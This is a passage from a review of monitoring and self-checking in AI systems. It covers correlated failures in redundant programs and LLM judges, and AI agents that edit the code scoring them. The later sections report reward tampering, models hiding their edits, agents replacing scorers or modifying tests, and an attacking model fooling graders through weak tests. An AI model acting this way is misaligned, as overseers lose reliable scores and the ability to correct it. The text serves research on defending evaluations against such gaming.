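The loop detects the missing reward, then uses a probabilistic network to assess the cause. The sensor may have stopped reporting or may be reporting wrong data, or the program's model of the world may be out of date. An earlier version responded to the violated expectation without assessing its cause. Schmill and colleagues added that step because one symptom can have several causes, and some causes can be identified only from a combination of symptoms.

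The loop multiplies the cost of each response by the probability that it will fail, and tries the response with the lowest result first. Suppose the delivery robot keeps raising alarms beside a new glass wall. Recalibrating the sensor takes 2 minutes and has a 15% chance of working, which gives 2 × 0.85 = 1.7. Relearning the map takes 10 minutes and has an 85% chance of working, which gives 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, so the robot relearns the map first. If the alarms continue, it tries the next response, and eventually it can ask for help or work on something else.

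The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. If the loop assigns a response a 100% chance of working, the result is zero regardless of the response's cost, so overconfident estimates could lead the loop to try the most expensive repair first.

Schmill and colleagues report that in several settings, learning programs with the loop outperformed standard ones after the rewards changed. They also built a player for Bolo, a tank video game, and found that the loop helped a simple planner cope with changes on the battlefield. The comparison with standard learners is more useful because it separates the effect of the loop from the effect of the learning program. However, the experimenters changed the rewards on a small grid, while the loop itself kept working. The gains are evidence that a system benefits from monitoring its object level, which is a different claim from Kennedy and Sloman's.

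The loop checks whether its repairs succeed, so it can detect when it chose a wrong response. But none of its three steps checks that the loop is still running or that nobody has altered its expectations. If an intruder changed the robot's expectations to accept any sensor reading, the loop would find no violation to assess.

Anderson and Perlis's underlying theory, *active logic*, comes closer to monitoring the monitor. Each step of reasoning takes one unit of time, and the program can look back at what it believed at earlier steps. If it finds both a statement and its opposite, it records the contradiction at the next step and can stop relying on both. That record is also one of the program's beliefs, so the program can later re-examine what its monitoring concluded. It still depends on the rule that finds contradictions, which can fail silently.

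Active logic also finds only direct contradictions. A conflict between two beliefs may become apparent only after a long chain of reasoning, and no general method can detect every such conflict. Anderson and Perlis accept that some conflicts will be missed, but expect an important one to produce a direct contradiction eventually.

### Monitors added from outside

*AWDRAT* (Shrobe, Laddaga and colleagues, 2007) puts the monitoring in *middleware*, a layer of software that supports an application from outside. It compares a running program with a model of how the program should behave, and provides fault containment, diagnosis and recovery. It also adapts when the available resources become more or less trustworthy. A program could therefore move its work off a computer that an intruder may have compromised, without waiting for confirmation.

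Designers otherwise tend to build such services separately for each application. A shared layer saves that work and lets engineers concentrate on making one monitor reliable. However, a bug in the layer could affect every application that uses it.

AWDRAT monitors an application thoroughly, but the services that Shrobe and colleagues list are for that application and do not show that AWDRAT also monitors itself. An intruder who altered AWDRAT's model could make it accept a corrupted program or "repair" a sound one. The model and the code that reads it would need their own protection, such as the measured start-up and attestation that guard other monitors.

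VIGIL, a program for supervising AI agents that appeared in December 2025, reads another agent's logs, diagnoses problems and proposes changes to the agent's instructions and code. In a case study of an agent that sent reminders late, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool failed because of a mismatch in data formats. VIGIL reported the error, produced a fallback diagnosis and drew up a repair plan.

This is closer to Kennedy and Sloman's aim than either AWDRAT or the Metacognitive Loop. But the tool failed with an error, which is the easiest kind of fault for a supervisor to notice. A tool that kept running and reported every late reminder as on time would have raised no error. A single case also can't show how often VIGIL would recover, or how often it would propose a repair that made things worse.

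### Why the results are hard to compare

These projects used different worlds, faults and measures of success, so their results can't show which design protects its monitoring best. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem more widely. It reviewed 36 designs that record their own internal processing over time, and found promising effects on adaptability and performance but a persistent lack of shared standards and benchmarks. Many designers drew directly on human psychology instead of earlier programs, so they kept re-solving problems that others had already solved.

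Few studies have examined the traces, and designs differ in what they record, how much detail they keep and how they analyse it. These differences make it hard to move a detector from one system to another. For example, a meta-level that has learned patterns of rule firings can't use the logs of an AI agent that has no such rules.

To compare the systems fairly, experimenters would need to plant the same faults, including silent ones, in each system's object level and monitoring, and give each system the same trusted backups. They would need to count needless repairs as well as missed faults, because a system that constantly replaced all its components might recover from every attack but collect no treasure.

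## Experiments: whether separate checkers fail independently

Adding a second detector, taking a majority vote or having meta-levels monitor one another helps only to the extent that the checkers fail on different cases. Designers often try to achieve this by having separate teams write the checkers or by using AI models from different companies. Researchers have tested both approaches and found many more shared errors than chance would produce.

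### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write their own program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. If each program fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together once in a million runs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs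 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already run on several million test cases.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently at their individual rates. The gap is much wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when less than one would be expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, because their result was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction and the threshold was 2.33.

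Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs also failed on all 71. A system that needed a correct majority from those three programs would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone.

Some of the shared failures came from the same gap in understanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Shared mistakes don't always cause this much overlap. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision, but this made programs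 fail together on only eight inputs.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming who later co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy of faults, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had not followed a rigorous development process, that the testing was inadequate, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. They also claimed that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had given different results.

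Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs' average failure rate, 0.0007, was far lower than the rates published for the UCLA experiments. The latest UCLA study had not reported failure rates or tested independence. It had found few identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Its specification was also longer and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

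The best support for their reply is a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics preferred, and one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs in this study also did not fail independently. Both experiments used students and fairly small programs, so the size of the effect may be different in industry, but poor development practice probably doesn't explain it.

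Another objection, from the critic Mark Joseph, was that a vote produces a wrong result only if most programs make similar errors at the same time, because otherwise the voter can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. Joseph's point is reasonable for systems with a safe fallback, such as a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red when its two programs disagree, or a delivery robot that could stop. But it doesn't help with two detectors that can only raise an alarm or stay silent. If both miss the same hazard, both stay silent, and there is no disagreement to detect.

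N-version programming did reduce failures in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that it was useless. Systems of three programs failed on an average of 40 inputs per million, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly one per million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the three-program systems varied greatly, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a designer who builds one system can't rely on getting the average benefit.

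### Why separate work can lead to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can be expected to fail together even if their authors never communicate. They give each input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on x. If someone picks two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² across the inputs that arise in use, and this average can be split into two parts:

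P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the checkers failed independently, their joint failure rate would equal the squared mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, so the joint failure rate matches this prediction only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose two programs each fail with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each program's mean failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But both can fail only on the hard inputs, where they do so with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Since only 1% of inputs are hard, the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, which is 100 times the rate expected under independence.

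The programs do not influence each other, but a failure in one is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the other has also failed from 0.1% to 10%. A majority vote among three such programs fails on 0.028% of inputs, compared with 0.1% for a single program. The vote therefore cuts failures by a factor of less than four. If the programs failed independently, it would cut them by a factor of more than 300.

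Voting can even raise the failure rate. If the hard 1% of inputs each cause 60% of programs to fail, a single program fails on 0.6% of all inputs and a vote among three fails on about 0.65%. With more programs, the rate approaches 1%, because the majority is usually wrong on a hard input. When each detector can raise the alarm alone, adding another never causes a miss, although it can add false alarms.

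The model describes the average over many possible pairs of programs rather than the particular pair a designer has. Estimating difficulty also takes many programs for the same task. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen could measure it in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function* because they had over six thousand programs. A project with two detectors usually has to measure directly how often they fail together.

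Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies similar reasoning to hardware whose failure probability varies with its surroundings. For example, two range sensors might both work well in a dim corridor and badly in direct sunlight. These models explain some of the shared failures that the common-cause fraction β summarises in one number.

### When AI models choose the same wrong answer

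Developers increasingly use AI language models as quality evaluators, or *judges*, because people can't read all the output that needs scoring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both answered wrongly.

When two models both missed a question, they often gave the same wrong answer. On one set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice among the wrong options. On another set of 14,042 four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no published link between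 them.

Knight and Leveson counted inputs on which programs failed together, while Kim and colleagues measured how similar the errors were when both models had failed. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone who doesn't know the answer.

The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested had apparently answered wrongly. On one question all 37 chose the same option, and on six others 36 did. In some cases the test was wrong, so researchers should check unanimous "errors" by hand before counting them against the models.

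Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only somewhat. On the four-option questions, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, this agreement was about 13 points higher. On the ten-option questions, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared underlying design about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5.

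*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Replacing two checkers with more capable ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors affect judging because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 four-option questions, gets 800 right, and marks another model's answers by comparing them with its own. The other model gets 600 right, including 550 that the judge also got right. The judge wrongly rejects the other 50. Both got 150 questions wrong. If they chose the same wrong option on a third of these, as expected by chance, the judge wrongly accepts 50 answers and the model's score is 600, which is correct. If they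 agreed on 60%, the judge wrongly accepts 90 answers and the score is 640. If they agreed on 80%, the score is 670.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used each judge's own answers as the answer key, which would give the judge itself a perfect score. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

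Real judges usually read an answer and decide whether it is correct, so they could in principle notice their own mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested judges of this kind. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't rate two models as similar just because both were accurate. Their measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

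The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. Nine judges then decided whether the free-text answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models are likely to resemble an accurate judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

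In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

Goel and colleagues cite studies from 2024 that found judges biased towards their own output. Some public rankings therefore exclude the judge's own model, but models that resemble the judge still have an advantage. The correlations don't show why. A judge might score answers higher when their style is familiar, or it might make the same factual errors as the other model. Rewriting all the answers in one style could help if style is the cause, but not if the models share errors. In either case, if the same AI model plans and scores a robot's deliveries, a high score is weak evidence that the deliveries went well.

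### How much a panel of judges adds

Some developers use a panel of several models to dilute the faults of any one judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors in a panel of ten and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. That may seem low, but it means that the ten provide only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n judges with an average error correlation of ρ gives the same figure:

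effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only about 4.6, and no panel could reach 4.8. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

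*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting the judges could raise this to three. The judges assessed how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, using three sets of examples with 100 human ratings per item.

A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often favoured that option. Someone with the correct answers could identify the best model and use it alone, but an autonomous system that scores new work usually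 doesn't have them.

Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a smaller group does. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data. This is sensible, but it makes those examples part of the trusted base.

### Which differences help and what they cost

Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model in which designers require the teams to use different methods. Each method has its own set of hard inputs, and using different methods helps only if those sets differ. In the earlier example, the two programs never fail together if the 1% of inputs that are hard for one method are all easy for the other. If half of the hard inputs are the same, the programs fail together once in 20,000 inputs, half as often as two programs built with the same method.

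Using different methods does not always make AI judges fail independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The two kinds made correlated errors, and using more advanced versions from each vendor did not change this. A decision model from another vendor showed the same pattern on six of seven sets of graded items. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, and two decision models are too few to judge the whole class.

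Running the same program on different data has helped in some cases. Identical programs normally fail on identical inputs, as the guidance computers on the Ariane 5 rocket did. But Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, so their internal states often differed. The pairs tolerated 82% of failures caused by software. In a separate experiment, researchers reran programs from the Knight and Leveson study on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. The chance of failing again ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. For the delivery robot, a second laser sweep from a few centimetres away might fix an error that occurs only at one exact angle, but the laser would still pass through the glass wall.

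A sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as sound, could detect the glass because glass reflects sound. Aircraft commonly carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude in different ways for the same reason. Littlewood and colleagues describe this as widespread engineering practice, not as the result of a controlled test. The benefit depends on the software that combines the readings, since a mistake there affects both sensors.

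Separately written programs can also help when professionals write them. In an experiment with programs built to commercial standards, adding a second program masked about 70% of the failures the main program would have had alone. But *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) leaves open which development practices reduce shared failures most.

Separate programs are expensive because each one needs its own coding and checking, and the project also has to build the voter and coordinate the teams. The teams can limit the cost by sharing one set of requirements and testing the programs against each other, but such tests can't reveal an error that all the programs share. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers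 that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used separately written software on its A320, A330 and A340.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that AI models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, so people are experimenting with many versions again. However, if one model writes every version, the same misunderstandings may appear in all of them. Panels of judges have a similar problem, since ten judges require ten evaluations but provide only as much information as about 3.5 independent judges.

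Before adding a second checker, a designer can run both on the same planted faults and count how many they both miss. Suppose two hazard detectors each miss 50 of 1,000 planted hazards. If they fail independently, they should miss about 2 or 3 of the same hazards. If they miss 30 of the same hazards, the second detector catches only 20 of the 50 that the first one misses. The planted hazards have to include difficult ones, such as glass walls.

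## Experiments: AI agents able to edit the code that scores them

Two checkers that fail on different cases still give no protection if the program they check can rewrite both. On the delivery robot, this could happen only if the planner had write access to the scoring file. Many AI agents have similar access, because they edit files and run commands on a computer that also holds their scoring program. Researchers have studied why an agent would change its scorer, how often agents do so in tests, and which barriers stop them.

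### Why changing the scorer can pay

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* tries actions and learns to choose those that bring a higher *reward*, which is a number. A *reward function* calculates that number, so it is the agent's quality evaluator. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) used diagrams of cause and effect to examine when an agent gains by interfering with this calculation. An agent has a reason to influence something only if its actions can affect that thing and that thing can raise the reward. A scoring file that the agent can edit meets both conditions.

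The running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the faulty function gives +1 per step for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. The table shows the value per step of three plans once the objects are in place.

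| Plan | Reward the agent receives | Value by the starting function | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Make diamonds count as +1 too, then bring everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will change its reward function and bring everything, which is worse for the user than doing nothing. But tampering takes time. If the honest plan takes 10 steps to set up and tampering takes 20, tampering brings more reward only in runs longer than 25 steps, so agents with long tasks have more to gain from it.

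An agent can also corrupt the function's input without changing the function. In another version of the grid, the agent can add false diamonds to its camera image, and the function rewards them as if they were real. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because protecting the function's code doesn't protect the data it reads.

### Removing the incentive

One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. The starting function gives tampering a value of 1 and bringing only the rocks a value of 2, so the agent no longer gains by tampering. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite all their own code. A delivery robot designed this way would have no reason to edit its scoring rule, because the edit would not get any parcel delivered sooner.

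But the agent on the grid would still avoid the user, because a correction to its reward function would lead it to bring the diamond, which scores −1 under its current function. It therefore protects a faulty reward function as carefully as a good one. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to walk around the user. It heads for the rocks, meets the user on the way, receives the correction and brings the diamond. However, it also makes no effort to protect a good function from accidental changes.

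These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the building's dispatch software used the robot's scoring rule to assign parcels, the robot could gain by changing the rule. The results also assume that the function assigns value to states of the world, not to which function is installed. If the agent foresees its own later behaviour, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might edit the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

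Another remedy uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. On the grid, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have rewarded diamonds in that case, so it pursues diamonds whichever reward function is installed. This agent can plan ahead for a correction, but the prediction may take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

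Everitt and colleagues also mention feedback on hypothetical actions, sometimes called *decoupled feedback* or decoupled approval. The supervisor rates an action chosen separately from the one the agent carries out. Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 6 and tampering deserves 2, but tampering adds 5 to any rating given at that moment. With ordinary feedback, tampering gets 7 and honest work 6. Now suppose one coin toss decides what the agent does and another decides which action the supervisor rates. Tampering then inflates half of each action's ratings, so honest work averages 8.5 and tampering 4.5. This works only if tampering raises both ratings equally, and someone has to rate actions without seeing their results.

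To address corrupted input, the paper discusses basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on what its camera shows. An agent needs accurate beliefs to plan well, so it has less reason to corrupt them than to corrupt the camera image. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs, which may be difficult when they are encoded as numbers inside a neural network.

All these arguments concern idealised agents. The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, and Everitt and colleagues left turning their principles into practical training methods to later work. They also doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents became more capable. Most of the experiments below still test isolation, which has the advantage that developers can add it without retraining the model.

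### A model that learned smaller forms of cheating first

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports an early test of whether a language model would tamper with its reward without being trained to. The researchers trained a model in a series of settings that each rewarded some form of cheating. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. In the final setting, which the researchers used only for testing, the model had access to a version of its own training code and could edit the part that set its reward.

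The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. Even if that model's true rate were 0.003%, the highest rate compatible with this result at the 95% confidence level, it would tamper only about once in 32,768 trials. The earlier training therefore very probably caused the tampering, although it remained rare.

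The researchers then trained the model not to flatter users, which reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it. Adding general harmlessness training during the series made no significant difference. Correcting the visible forms of cheating may therefore leave some of the less visible ones in place.

The conditions were artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how models in everyday use would behave.

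Later models have tampered without such preparation. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from other researchers' tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed one model reading answers that the scorer had already calculated and another replacing the scorer with a version that accepted everything. In ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the instructions and can be passed only by cheating, some agents modified the tests. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into another company's systems while looking for material related to their tasks. The low rate of tampering in the 2024 experiment came from an older model in an unusual setting, so the experiment is now mainly useful as evidence of one way that tampering can arise.

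### Locking the scorer

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured tampering under different levels of access. Their agents had to improve programs for three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising objects in small images, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each run took place in a fresh folder containing the training program, the data and the scoring program, and the agent could propose changes to any of the files.

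The researchers distinguished evaluator tampering from *data leakage*, in which the training program reads the test data or its answers, so the model can then score well by memorising the test. To detect both, they compared the scoring program's digest with the original's, logged which files the training program opened, and compared the reported score with one from a clean copy of the scorer.

The experiment used four access regimes. One let the agent edit the scorer and let the training program read the test data. Another took the score from a clean copy of the scorer outside the folder, so the agent's edits could not affect it. A third left the scorer editable but blocked the training program from reading test data, and the strictest combined both protections. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent succeeded.

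| Access regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Ordinary agents, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks, designed to do the worst an agent could do under these rules, show that neither protection replaces the other, since even an unaltered scorer will give a high score to a model that has memorised the answers. The ordinary agents were told to improve the score but not to cheat. They tried to change the scorer in about half of their runs but never tried to read the test data, so locking the scorer was enough to stop every attempt.

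The tampering rate was 0.5 for both models. Each model ran equally often in two agent designs, so the rate would be 0.5 if one design edited the evaluator every time and the other never did. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the two designs, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the figure mostly reflects how one design was built and is weak evidence of how often agents in general tamper.

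Atinafu and Cohen count any proposed change to the evaluation program as a tampering attempt, even though some edits could be clumsy but harmless. Many of the edits did matter, because reported scores were well above the true ones when agents could edit the scorer. The control agent produced no false alarms, but it made no edits at all, so the test doesn't show whether the detectors can distinguish tampering from harmless changes.

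The models were also small, with about 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and far less capable than current coding agents. A weak model may edit the scorer because it misunderstands the task, while a more capable one might make that mistake less often but be better at getting around the lock.

No attempt succeeded against the locked scorer, as expected, because the reported score came from the clean copy by design. The lock worked as intended in these runs, but the researchers did not test it against an agent that escaped its folder. Their file log could also miss reads made by other programs that the training program started.

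Locking the scorer increased the median run time by 25 to 31% with ordinary agents, while using both protections with the control agent added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' repeated evaluations, each of which required further trusted checks. The added time is modest for a final test but could add up for a developer who runs thousands of trials.

### Keeping the answers away from the agent's code

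Using a clean copy of the scorer does not always prevent tampering. The scorer usually has to run the agent's program to test it, and the program can then interfere with whatever runs alongside it, even if the agent has already stopped working.

Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench for this problem. It uses *privilege separation*, which divides a system into parts and gives each only the access it needs. The agent works in one environment, its code runs in another, and a separate component, the Oracle, holds the answers and determines whether the work passes.

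In one task, the agent has to add a feature to the program that runs ABS, a small programming language. The feature extracts letters from a text at regular intervals. For example, "abcdef"[::2] should take every second letter and return "ace".

1. The agent edits the ABS program in its own environment. It can try out expressions there, but the results don't count towards its score.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed in the folders meant for its work. Test files and anything the agent changed elsewhere stay behind.
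3. SplitBench adds the copied files to a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the modified ABS program.
4. The Oracle sends the expression "abcdef"[::2] to this second environment, without the expected answer.
5. A small program called an adapter runs the expression and returns the result without judging it.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right format and is not too large. The Oracle then compares it with the stored answer, "ace".

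The original test keeps the expression, the answer and the comparison in one file, which runs in the same environment as the agent's code. That code could interfere with the comparison or report a false pass. Under SplitBench, the agent's code can take over the whole second environment, including the adapter, but a false report of success still won't pass the test because the Oracle accepts only the answer "ace".

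The full ABS task has 109 such inputs in four groups. SplitBench runs each group in a fresh environment that it destroys afterwards, so one group can't leave anything behind for the next. The second environment also has no network connection. The Oracle meets much the same conditions as Anderson's reference monitor, since the agent cannot alter it and every verdict has to pass through it. However, SplitBench still relies on the software that separates the environments, its own components, and the people who wrote the tests.

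The researchers tried to convert all 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work, and DeepSWE, which covers longer programming jobs. They succeeded with 180. Of the other 22, 14 didn't fit the design, for instance because the result had to be a running service or meet a speed target, and the other eight failed for other reasons, such as size limits. AI agents did the conversions, at a typical cost of about $10 per task.

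To check that the converted tasks still graded work in the same way, the researchers had two AI agents attempt them, then ran both the original grader and SplitBench's grader on the resulting files. The graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last disagreement involved a program that behaved differently from one run to the next. SplitBench also wrongly rejected seven attempts without grading them because of an error in two conversions. The 98.7% excludes these attempts, and counting them as disagreements would lower it to 98.2%.

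The agents passed roughly as many tasks under SplitBench as under the original graders and spent about as long on them. One agent passed 142 tasks in each of its two runs under the original graders, compared with 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The other passed 121 and 120 under the original graders, compared with 118 and 125. Some of this variation is chance, because the agents attempted every task afresh in each run.

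### Attacks on the separated grader

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to pass the tasks without solving them. It attempted each of the 180 tasks twice, once knowing only SplitBench's general design and once with access to the task's grading code but not the answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of these 360 attempts. The table shows how the others ended.

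| Outcome | Knew the design | Also had the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the feature | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

SplitBench rejected 84% of the attempts by the less informed attacker and 75% of those by the better informed one. These percentages also depend on the quality of the original tests. Not counting passes through weak tests or public answers, the better informed attacker got through only 4 times in 168 attempts.

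For comparison, Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers moved the grader to a separate environment but still computed its verdict where the agent's code ran. An attacker that could read the grader succeeded in 63% of its attempts. The tasks and attackers differed, so the gap between 63% and 25% is only a rough indication of how much keeping the answers elsewhere helps.

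The original graders were much easier to fool. In a smaller set of attacks on them, 71 of 96 completed attempts passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. The attacking model's safeguards stopped nearly three-quarters of all attempts in this set, so the figures don't give a reliable success rate.

During the conversions, the original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's zero was guaranteed, because the researchers admitted a conversion only after it had rejected every attack prepared for it. The later campaign is better evidence, because the attacker was not limited to the prepared attacks.

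The later campaign was also limited, because the researchers told the attacker not to escape its environment, attack the network components or seek extra permissions on the machine. They reviewed the code and settings for those parts themselves. The finding of no flaws therefore covers only the path from submitted work to verdict, with one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. An agent that could try hundreds of times might find some.

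Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the conversions, reviewed them and attacked them. Copies of one model are likely to overlook some of the same things, as panels of similar judges do. The reviewer did miss one error, a comment in an Oracle's code that contained the correct answer, but the better informed attacker found it. A model from another company might have found mistakes that all the copies missed. It would also be worth attacking the 87 of 112 DeepSWE conversions in which SplitBench accepts the original test program's report on whether old features still work, because an agent's code could falsify that report.

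### Why isolation cannot repair a weak test

In most of the successful attacks, the agent submitted work that the grader's test accepted but should have rejected. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to count the word fragments in a collection of text and write the number to a file. The test checks only whether the right number appears somewhere in that file, so one attempt passed with a file full of numbers. SplitBench kept the answer secret and ran the test exactly as written.

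The ABS task shows how this can happen with a sensible-looking test. Suppose "abcdef"[::2] were the only expression in the test. A program that always took every second letter would return "ace" and pass, even though it would fail on expressions that take every third letter. More isolation would not help, because the Oracle would still receive the correct output for the only expression tested. Adding an expression with a different step would expose the mistake.

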